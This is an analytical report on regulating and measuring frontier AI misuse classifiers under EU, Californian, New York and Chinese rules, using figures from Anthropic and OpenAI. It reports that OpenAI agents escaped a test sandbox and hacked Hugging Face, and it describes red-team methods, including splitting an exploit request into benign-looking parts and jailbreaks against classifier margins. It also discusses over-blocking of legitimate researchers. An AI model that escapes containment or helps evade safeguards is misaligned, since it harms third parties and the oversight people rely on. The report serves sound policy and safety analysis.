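Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to comply with Article 55 either way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. A developer that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. When the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool, *AI developers see EU code of practice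 confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to classifiers. Meta had not signed. In July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Commission can therefore ask Anthropic to show how its classifiers satisfy Measure 5.1, but with Meta it has to start from the Act's more general wording and judge whatever safeguards the company puts forward.

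The Commission alone enforces these duties. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, those powers include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The Commission can also require a developer to add mitigations or restrict a model, and it can impose fines of up to €600 million on a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. The Commission will depend heavily on this power, because outsiders can learn very little about a classifier without the developer's cooperation.

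Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. This delay applies to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, but not to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. In a statement published with the final text, they supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and called for higher pay and faster recruitment, as at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. If that happened without more staff or a higher threshold, the AI Office would have little time to examine how each developer filters requests.

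### How SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The law requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it has no list of safeguards comparable to the one in Measure 5.1.

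The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, applies mitigations, reviews before release whether they are adequate, and uses third parties to assess them. The developer largely chooses what to say about each subject.

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to run a classifier on every biology question once a model could help a novice make a weapon, but later turns the classifier off to save money. Before 2026, the developer would only have broken a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can ask a court to penalize the developer for failing to comply with its framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the developer can't hide the change.

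SB 53 allows a developer to change the commitments in its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. The Attorney General has little basis for objecting to a weak framework that covers the required subjects. EU signatories also write their own frameworks, and must review every year whether they have followed them. But the Commission can find a signatory's safeguards inadequate even if the company has followed its framework.

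SB 53 may also discourage developers from making precise promises. A company that promises to flag 99 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests could break the law if a software update lowered the figure to 97. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Such vague wording was already common before SB 53 took effect, and the threat of penalties gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep it. If regulators want companies to publish error rates in their frameworks, they may have to require it.

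The law's definition of catastrophic risk further limits its reach. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but only if the model contributes in particular ways. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Someone who gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack himself seems to fall outside this part of the definition, even though cyber classifiers exist largely to stop such people. Developers can still cover this kind of misuse in their frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do. It is less clear how far California could enforce promises that go beyond the risks SB 53 covers.

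### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

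The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to detect a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. In the group's view, the framework required these safeguards for any model at the High level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not appear to have them before the release. The dispute did not concern misuse classifiers, which OpenAI had in place. OpenAI told developers that it expected those classifiers to send only a very small portion of traffic to the older GPT-5.2.

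OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the system card released with the model.

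Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. He argued that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project also questioned the evidence on autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it believes can serve as proxies. The Midas Project said OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

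Calvin's objection matters for every framework. If a company can settle an ambiguity in a system card on the day it releases a model, outsiders learn much less from its published promise than SB 53 seems intended to give them, because they would have to wait for the next release to find out what the promise meant. However, companies wrote these technical documents before the law existed, and some of the wording probably is unclear. A court would have to decide whether the system card explained the old rule or introduced a new one.

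OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it did not have definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but decided to treat it as High anyway. That decision triggered the framework's stricter safeguards and exposed OpenAI to the complaint. A company that had waited for firmer evidence could have released a similar model with fewer legal duties. If developers come to see cautious classification as a legal risk, SB 53 could make them slower to raise a model's risk level.

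The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No ruling, settlement or penalty over the allegation has become public. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts questioned the same group of safeguards again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. This time they doubted the safeguards for large-scale use of models inside OpenAI.

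The case shows that outsiders can compare a framework with a company's conduct and make a specific accusation. It has not shown whether the state can hold the company accountable for a breach. If a developer had promised misuse classifiers and then left them out, the accusation would be simpler, because the only question would be whether the classifiers exist. But a complaint that they miss too many attacks would probably run into the same problem as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Both sides would argue over a term the company had never defined precisely, using tests the company had designed.

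Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that companies adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it. He was criticizing OpenAI, which he believed had failed to meet even that low standard. The law can't guarantee good classifiers because the penalty depends on the gap between what a company promised and what it did, so a company that promises very little faces little risk of a penalty.

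### California's lawsuit under older laws

California used laws much older than SB 53 when it took a frontier developer to court. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

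California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he said that developers must ensure their models neither carry out *nor enable* cyberattacks, during testing or in service. Enabling an attack would include helping a malicious user, so Bonta evidently believes that developers already have some legal responsibility for misuse.

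The lawsuit he filed on 16 November is narrower. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a civil statute on public nuisance. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper containment or oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. It contrasts these experiments with OpenAI's publicly released models, which it acknowledges have safeguards, so the handling of users' flagged requests is not the main target.

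One part of the argument could still affect misuse classifiers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying it had appropriate safeguards, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 would penalise similar conduct where it concerned the published framework, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices in general. If the court accepts the argument, a developer could also face legal risk for misleading claims in a blog post or on a help page, such as saying that automated checks run on every request when they do not. Companies might respond by describing their safeguards more accurately or by saying less about them.

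California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened since July.

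The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state still doesn't know the full scope of the problem, which the state attributes to OpenAI's failure to answer its detailed questions. If the state is right, even an official with subpoena powers can struggle to find out how a developer's safeguards performed. The EU's Model Reports may avoid some of this trouble because developers must provide the information before anything goes wrong.

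In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, under the same law. They too rely on incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the older law gives private groups a way to sue that SB 53 does not. They will have to show that they have lost money or property, as California requires for private claims of this kind.

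OpenAI now wants a stricter SB 53. In a statement covered by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These amendments would address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but they would not change developers' obligations to users whose requests they flag, or how many malicious requests a classifier may miss.

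State laws also face federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and in September 2026 he and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary standards. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. The Unfair Competition Law is less exposed to this dispute because it applies to all kinds of businesses.

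### Audits in New York, Illinois and California

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. Large developers will have to publish a framework for severe risks and comply with it, and the Attorney General can sue those that don't. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, may be a more important difference than the penalties. Permanent staff could read the frameworks as companies publish them, whereas a small watchdog group made the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

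Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties but lets it decide how much they examine. The Attorney General is likely to learn of a failure only from a whistleblower, an incident or a critic who notices a contradiction in the company's documents. A regular auditor with access to internal records could check whether a promised classifier ran throughout the year, how often staff switched it off, and whether the tests took place before release.

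An audit can only be as demanding as the standard it checks against. If a developer has promised to keep its classifier's recall above a certain level on a named test, an auditor can repeat the test. If the developer has promised only "robust and effective safeguards", the auditor can confirm that safeguards exist and that somebody reviewed them, but must use their own judgement to decide whether they work well enough. Auditors may disagree about this, and the developer will prefer the more lenient ones.

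Two California bills deal with who the assessors should be. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. Early drafts of SB 813, from the same year, would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models against safety standards the bodies had developed. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage.

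Under the approach in SB 813, a certifying body could set acceptable error rates for misuse classifiers, so legislators would not have to. It could require a classifier to catch a given share of dangerous requests while blocking no more than a given share of legitimate ones, and could revise both figures as attacks changed. Developers would have a reason to meet them, because certification would help them in court. But if several bodies competed for developers' business, the certifiers would have a reason to set figures that were easy to meet. The state would then need to know how accurate a misuse classifier can realistically be in order to judge the certifiers' standards.

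## How accurate must a misuse classifier be?

Unlike European and American laws, Chinese standards set numerical thresholds for accuracy, at least for refusals. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. But the test mostly covers political and discriminatory content, so a pass reveals little about how a model handles requests involving cyberattacks or weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own figures, but many of these measure how often a safeguard triggers, not how often it is wrong.

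A single percentage would not be enough to specify how accurate a misuse classifier must be, because serious misuse is so rare that a classifier can make very few mistakes and still flag mostly innocent users.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95 per cent, so it catches 95 of the 100. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign requests that it flags, is only 0.1 per cent, but that amounts to about 10,000 requests a day. The classifier therefore flags about 10,095 requests in all, and fewer than one in 100 of them is harmful.

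The general formula is:

precision = (recall × harmful share) ÷ (recall × harmful share + false-positive rate × benign share)

Precision depends as much on the base rate, the harmful share of all requests, as on the quality of the classifier. If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100,000, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, its precision would be 99.9 per cent. A developer could truthfully report 99.9 per cent precision on such a test even if almost all the users the classifier flagged in practice were innocent.

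Fixing this with one check is very hard, because to reach 50 per cent precision at the original base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one benign request in 105,000. Developers therefore add a second, more careful check. Suppose it examines everything the first check flagged, and confirms 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the benign ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
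|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Both checks | 85.5 on average | about 100 | about 46 per cent | 85.5 per cent |

The second check removes 99 per cent of the false positives, but it also releases nine or ten harmful requests that the first check caught. It cannot recover the five that the first check missed, because it only processes requests that the first check flagged.

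These results assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, so that the second is as accurate on requests the first has flagged as on any others. In practice, they will probably make some of the same mistakes. When a programmer asks about exploitable flaws in her own code, the first check may flag her request because it looks like an attack, and the second could easily flag it for the same reason. If the second check confirmed 10 per cent of the benign flags instead of 1 per cent, 1,000 benign requests would remain flagged and precision would fall to about 8 per cent. Recall depends much less on this assumption. If the checks would separately catch 95 and 90 per cent of harmful requests, the two in sequence will catch between 85 and 90 per cent, however much their mistakes overlap.

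The two checks in a working system may not be independent. In the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activations, and a separate language model then decides whether to block, taking the probe's result into account. The first check can also be much looser than in the example. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, it passed about a tenth of traffic to the second check. At that rate, the second check in the example would receive about a million benign requests and would have to clear 99.99 per cent of them to leave only 100 false positives.

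What the developer does with the flags determines whether a precision of 1 per cent is acceptable. If a flag only triggers a closer automated look, 10,000 mistakes a day use some computation and cause short delays. But a developer that closed an account for every flag would shut out 10,000 innocent people a day to stop 95 harmful requests.

### China's refusal tests

In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set limits on how often a generative AI model may answer questions it should refuse or refuse questions it should answer. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires a company that offers generative AI to the public to compile at least 500 questions of each kind and test its model on at least 300 drawn at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should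 refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer, which allows up to 15 mistakes in each sample of 300.

The company can run the test itself or hire someone else to do it. It submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities. If the model does not meet a limit, the company has to explain why and describe how it plans to comply.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same limits and sample sizes but puts them in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others, but sets no limit on how often it may fail. It does require at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed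 risks. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write in a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

The questions that a model should refuse must cover 17 risks. Eight concern what the standards call socialist core values, and include inciting separatism and promoting terrorism. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The 2024 document mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons only as dangers that companies should keep in mind, and does not require test questions about them.

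The questions that a model should answer cover neighbouring subjects, such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. This is sensible because a model that refuses too much usually refuses harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. A developer could test a biology classifier the same way, with one set of questions about weapons and another about vaccines and food poisoning. An average over all user requests would hide mistakes about vaccines, because far more requests are for things like recipes and spreadsheets.

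However, 300 questions are far too few to measure rare errors. If a model wrongly refused none of 300 benign questions, its true error rate could still be close to 1 per cent, or 100,000 wrong refusals a day in the invented example. A model that only just passed, at 5 per cent, would wrongly refuse 500,000 a day. A tester would need about 10,000 benign questions to see ten mistakes from a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

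The test also doesn't account for persistent attackers. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request, break it into parts or copy a jailbreak from the internet. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned something from each refusal would have a better chance. But ten attempts would also produce nine or ten flags on the same account, which would give the developer a good chance of noticing. Running through a list of questions once measures neither effect, even if the company updates the list every month, as both Chinese documents advise.

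### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure is a fallback rate, which can be very different from the false-positive rate.

A false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that are flagged, whereas Anthropic's fallback rate is the share of all sessions with at least one fallback. The fallback rate therefore includes sessions in which the classifier correctly flagged a request, and it counts a long session with one flagged request the same as a session in which every request was flagged. If each session contained 20 requests and flags fell at random, a 5 per cent fallback rate would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26 per cent of requests.

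The average fallback rate is a poor guide to any particular user's experience, because flags are not random. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4 per cent of sessions and trigger a fallback in all of them, while other users do so in 1 per cent of theirs. The average would still be just under 5 per cent. Most people would rarely notice the safeguards, but the specialists would find the new model little better than the old one.

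Anthropic's earlier classifiers interrupted fewer people, largely because they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests in early 2025, the first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the successor refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. These refusal figures are closer to false-positive rates, because harmful requests are so rare that nearly all the refusals were probably mistakes. In the invented example, 0.05 per cent would be 5,000 requests a day.

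Anthropic is also unclear about what counts as a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, the term covers uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher's virology question falls back to a weaker model, that is not a false positive under this definition, because Anthropic means to block dual-use virology. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's release announcement, the term covers any benign content that the system flags, which would include her question. A developer can report a much lower error rate by using the narrower definition, without changing how it handles any request.

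### The August 2026 biology update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5 that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own testing. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules from which it learns what to flag, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts to comment, prepared new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

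The update mainly helps people with everyday questions. Users can ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and clinicians can get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model, so Anthropic considers Fable 5 not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

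A reduction of 85 per cent doesn't show what the rate was before or after. If the old classifier flagged 90 of every 100 elementary biology questions, the new one would flag 13 or 14; if the old one flagged 20, the new one would flag three. A student would find 13 or 14 flags irritating but might not notice three.

Anthropic has also described the improvement in two ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks in general had fallen by 85 per cent. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85 per cent less often on *benign* requests about *elementary* biology and medicine. Both statements may be true, since elementary questions could easily make up most of the traffic, but only the September version makes clear that researchers should not expect the same reduction.

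The August announcement gives no figure for recall. Anthropic reports that the new classifier "generally" triggers on the requests it should stop, so some dangerous questions that the old classifier would have blocked may now get through. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the old classifier blocked almost all biology, so a much narrower one probably blocks fewer dangerous questions.

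### Fewer cyber interventions in Fable 5.1

Anthropic reports a similar improvement in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026. In the release announcement, it claims 60 per cent fewer false positives in one passage, and in another it says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should expect on average around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. These figures measure different things, because interventions include correct ones as well as false positives.

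Part of the reduction comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, whereas Fable 5 would not. A programmer who wants her own software checked now gets an answer from the model she chose, but the classifier may be no better at distinguishing her from someone who stole the code. Anthropic has decided to help both of them find vulnerabilities but to block requests to write exploits. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

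Anthropic compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", but those had changed since the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company retrained a classifier after a US government order in June, and the classifier then flagged benign coding requests more often. If the 60 per cent is relative to that retrained classifier, some of the improvement only reverses this increase.

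One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring the false-positive rate because, unlike the session figures, it starts from requests already labeled benign. Anthropic used a language model to search cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Claude Opus 5's. The labels may be wrong, however, because the language model has to infer users' purposes from what they write, just as the classifier does.

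### How many attacks get through?

Anthropic publishes less about missed attacks, and its figures come from tests because nobody can count the misuse that goes unnoticed in real traffic. Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on the company's set of harmful cyber requests that Anthropic describes the test as fully saturated, meaning it is now too easy for further improvement to show up. This is reassuring about the kinds of attack in the test set, but recall could be much lower for new kinds.

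In over 99 per cent of cases, the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June blocks the jailbreak technique that led to the government order. Anthropic knew which technique to target when it trained this classifier, so the figure is closer to a measure of how well the retraining fixed one vulnerability than to a general recall rate.

Tests with an active attacker are more informative. Anthropic runs one in which a language model without safeguards plays the attacker and tries to get Fable 5.1 to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, so the reduction in false positives does not seem to have weakened the safeguards, at least against this attacker.

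The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. These results cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the classifiers.

Another outside test shows why recall on individual requests can be misleading. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The classifier was arguably right to allow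 each request, so even 100 per cent recall on single requests would not have prevented these attacks. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would make the four cases less serious.

The system card also contains a pair of figures that resemble China's. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent of benign prompts about sensitive subjects in Anthropic's chat service and none through the programming interface. It gave a harmless response to 99.53 per cent of harmful prompts in the chat service and 94.67 per cent through the interface, where it had no system prompt with safety instructions. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

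Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect only the model's own judgement. A user who saw the 0.34 per cent figure might expect almost no unnecessary interruptions, then find that a classifier sends nearly every question about virology to another model. Any standard for accuracy would therefore have to specify whether it applied to the model, the classifiers or both together, though only the combined figure matters to users.

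### What OpenAI has disclosed

The two-stage monitor on GPT-6 Astra continues an approach OpenAI has used since its 2025 release of ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. Having the first stage check only the subject should help recall, because it is easier to recognise that a conversation is about biology than to judge what the user intends. But the reasoning model examines only what the fast classifier passes on, so the system cannot catch a disguised request that the classifier misses.

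There is no known public figure for the combined recall of Astra's two stages. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak requests in OpenAI's cyber tests, but that figure measures the model's own refusals, not the recall of the two stages. The number of accounts that OpenAI acts against doesn't measure recall either, because it depends on how many people attempt misuse as well as on how many OpenAI catches.

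In a safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The requests came from real use and from people trying to get past the safeguards. A developer cannot improve both measures simply by moving a threshold, so the result means the newer model is better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. But the comparison is with an earlier OpenAI model, so it does not show how many errors remain.

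OpenAI assesses whether the model completes an unsafe request safely, rather than whether it refuses. Asked about a poison, a model could explain the symptoms and treatment but leave out how to make it. The Chinese test would count that answer as a failure if the question was on the list to refuse. OpenAI's approach is fairer to users with legitimate reasons for asking, but someone has to judge how much of each answer is dangerous. Two developers whose models give identical answers could report different success rates.

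### The safety margin and who pays for it

Some false positives are deliberate because they fall within the safety margin a developer has chosen. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because that model is more capable, but it expects fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally intervene. If that point is set well within the range of harmless requests, the attacker gains help with something like routine debugging, and dangerous requests remain blocked. Anthropic regarded the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this sense. A universal jailbreak would bypass the whole margin and unlock the dangerous requests too.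 Anthropic had found none by then, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might block requests it believes to be innocent. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a benign one. Blocking does less harm on average whenever

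*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If answering one harmful request would do a million times as much damage as blocking a benign one, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A great many questions about viruses would exceed that threshold. A wide margin is easier to justify with fallback than with refusal, because a weaker answer is less of a loss to the user than no answer, which makes *C* smaller.

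Nobody knows these quantities well. *H* should include only the extra damage that the model makes possible, which may be small if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. *C* can be much larger than one user's annoyance. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked such work would protect the public from a possible poisoner but delay a medicine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so developers have no agreed way to choose the values.

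The trade-off also changes as the threshold falls. Suppose the developer in the invented example lowers its threshold, raising recall from 95 to 99 per cent and the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. It now catches four more harmful requests a day but blocks about 90,000 more benign ones, or 22,500 for each extra catch, compared with about 105 per catch at the old threshold. Blocking that many more benign requests could be justified to stop four attempts to spread a lethal virus, but almost certainly not to stop four attempts to write a phishing email. A single required recall for all kinds of misuse would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

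The safety margin mostly burdens people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. At Fable 5's launch, they were biologists, chemists, doctors and security specialists. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would frustrate these users, but said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. The margin benefits the public as a whole, including people who have never used an AI model.

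False positives occasionally affect other users. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows. It gave the model a score of zero on the tasks where safeguards intervened. Neither benchmark tests hacking or laboratory skill, so at least some of the interventions were probably false positives.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that critics of the margin wrongly compare Fable 5 with a version that has perfect classifiers, which users can't choose. If Anthropic had not accepted crude classifiers, he writes, users would have had the older Opus model for all their requests instead of about 5 per cent of them. He still wants that rate to fall to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

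His argument is persuasive for someone who uses Fable 5 mostly for other things, but less so for a virologist, who would get Opus for almost all her work either way. It also justifies a crude classifier only until a better one is feasible. Anthropic took about two months to remove 85 per cent of biology fallbacks in its tests, which suggests that many of the original blocks resulted from haste and were not necessary for safety. At launch, the company said it had prioritised releasing the model soon over narrowing its safeguards.

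Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers notice a blocked request at once and can switch to a competitor, but attackers will not report a missed attack, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Competition will therefore tend to push developers towards narrower safety margins, even if their classifiers are not yet accurate enough to make that safe.

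## Where does a flagged request go, and how can a legitimate user get access?

Where a flagged request goes depends on its subject and on the model the user chose. Anthropic sends most flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older Claude model, but blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning. OpenAI has rerouted cybersecurity requests in the past but now seems to rely more on blocking them. Both companies let security professionals apply for looser restrictions, but neither currently describes a way to appeal a rejection.

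### Anthropic's routes for each subject

Anthropic's recent Opus models had up to four kinds of classifier in October 2026, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a similar arrangement for the more capable Fable models.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
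|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | No classifier | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model | Unclear |

The cyber classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 screen for requests to write exploits, search compiled programs for flaws or carry out penetration tests. The biology classifiers on Opus 5.5 cover dual-use subjects, much as Fable 5's do. The AI-development classifiers cover a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and Anthropic says they shouldn't affect most machine-learning work.

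Anthropic appears to choose where to send a flagged request based on how capable the weaker model is in that subject. Opus 5 is capable enough in cybersecurity to need strict cyber classifiers, so flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. In biology, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious risks, so Opus 5 can answer questions that the stronger models may not.

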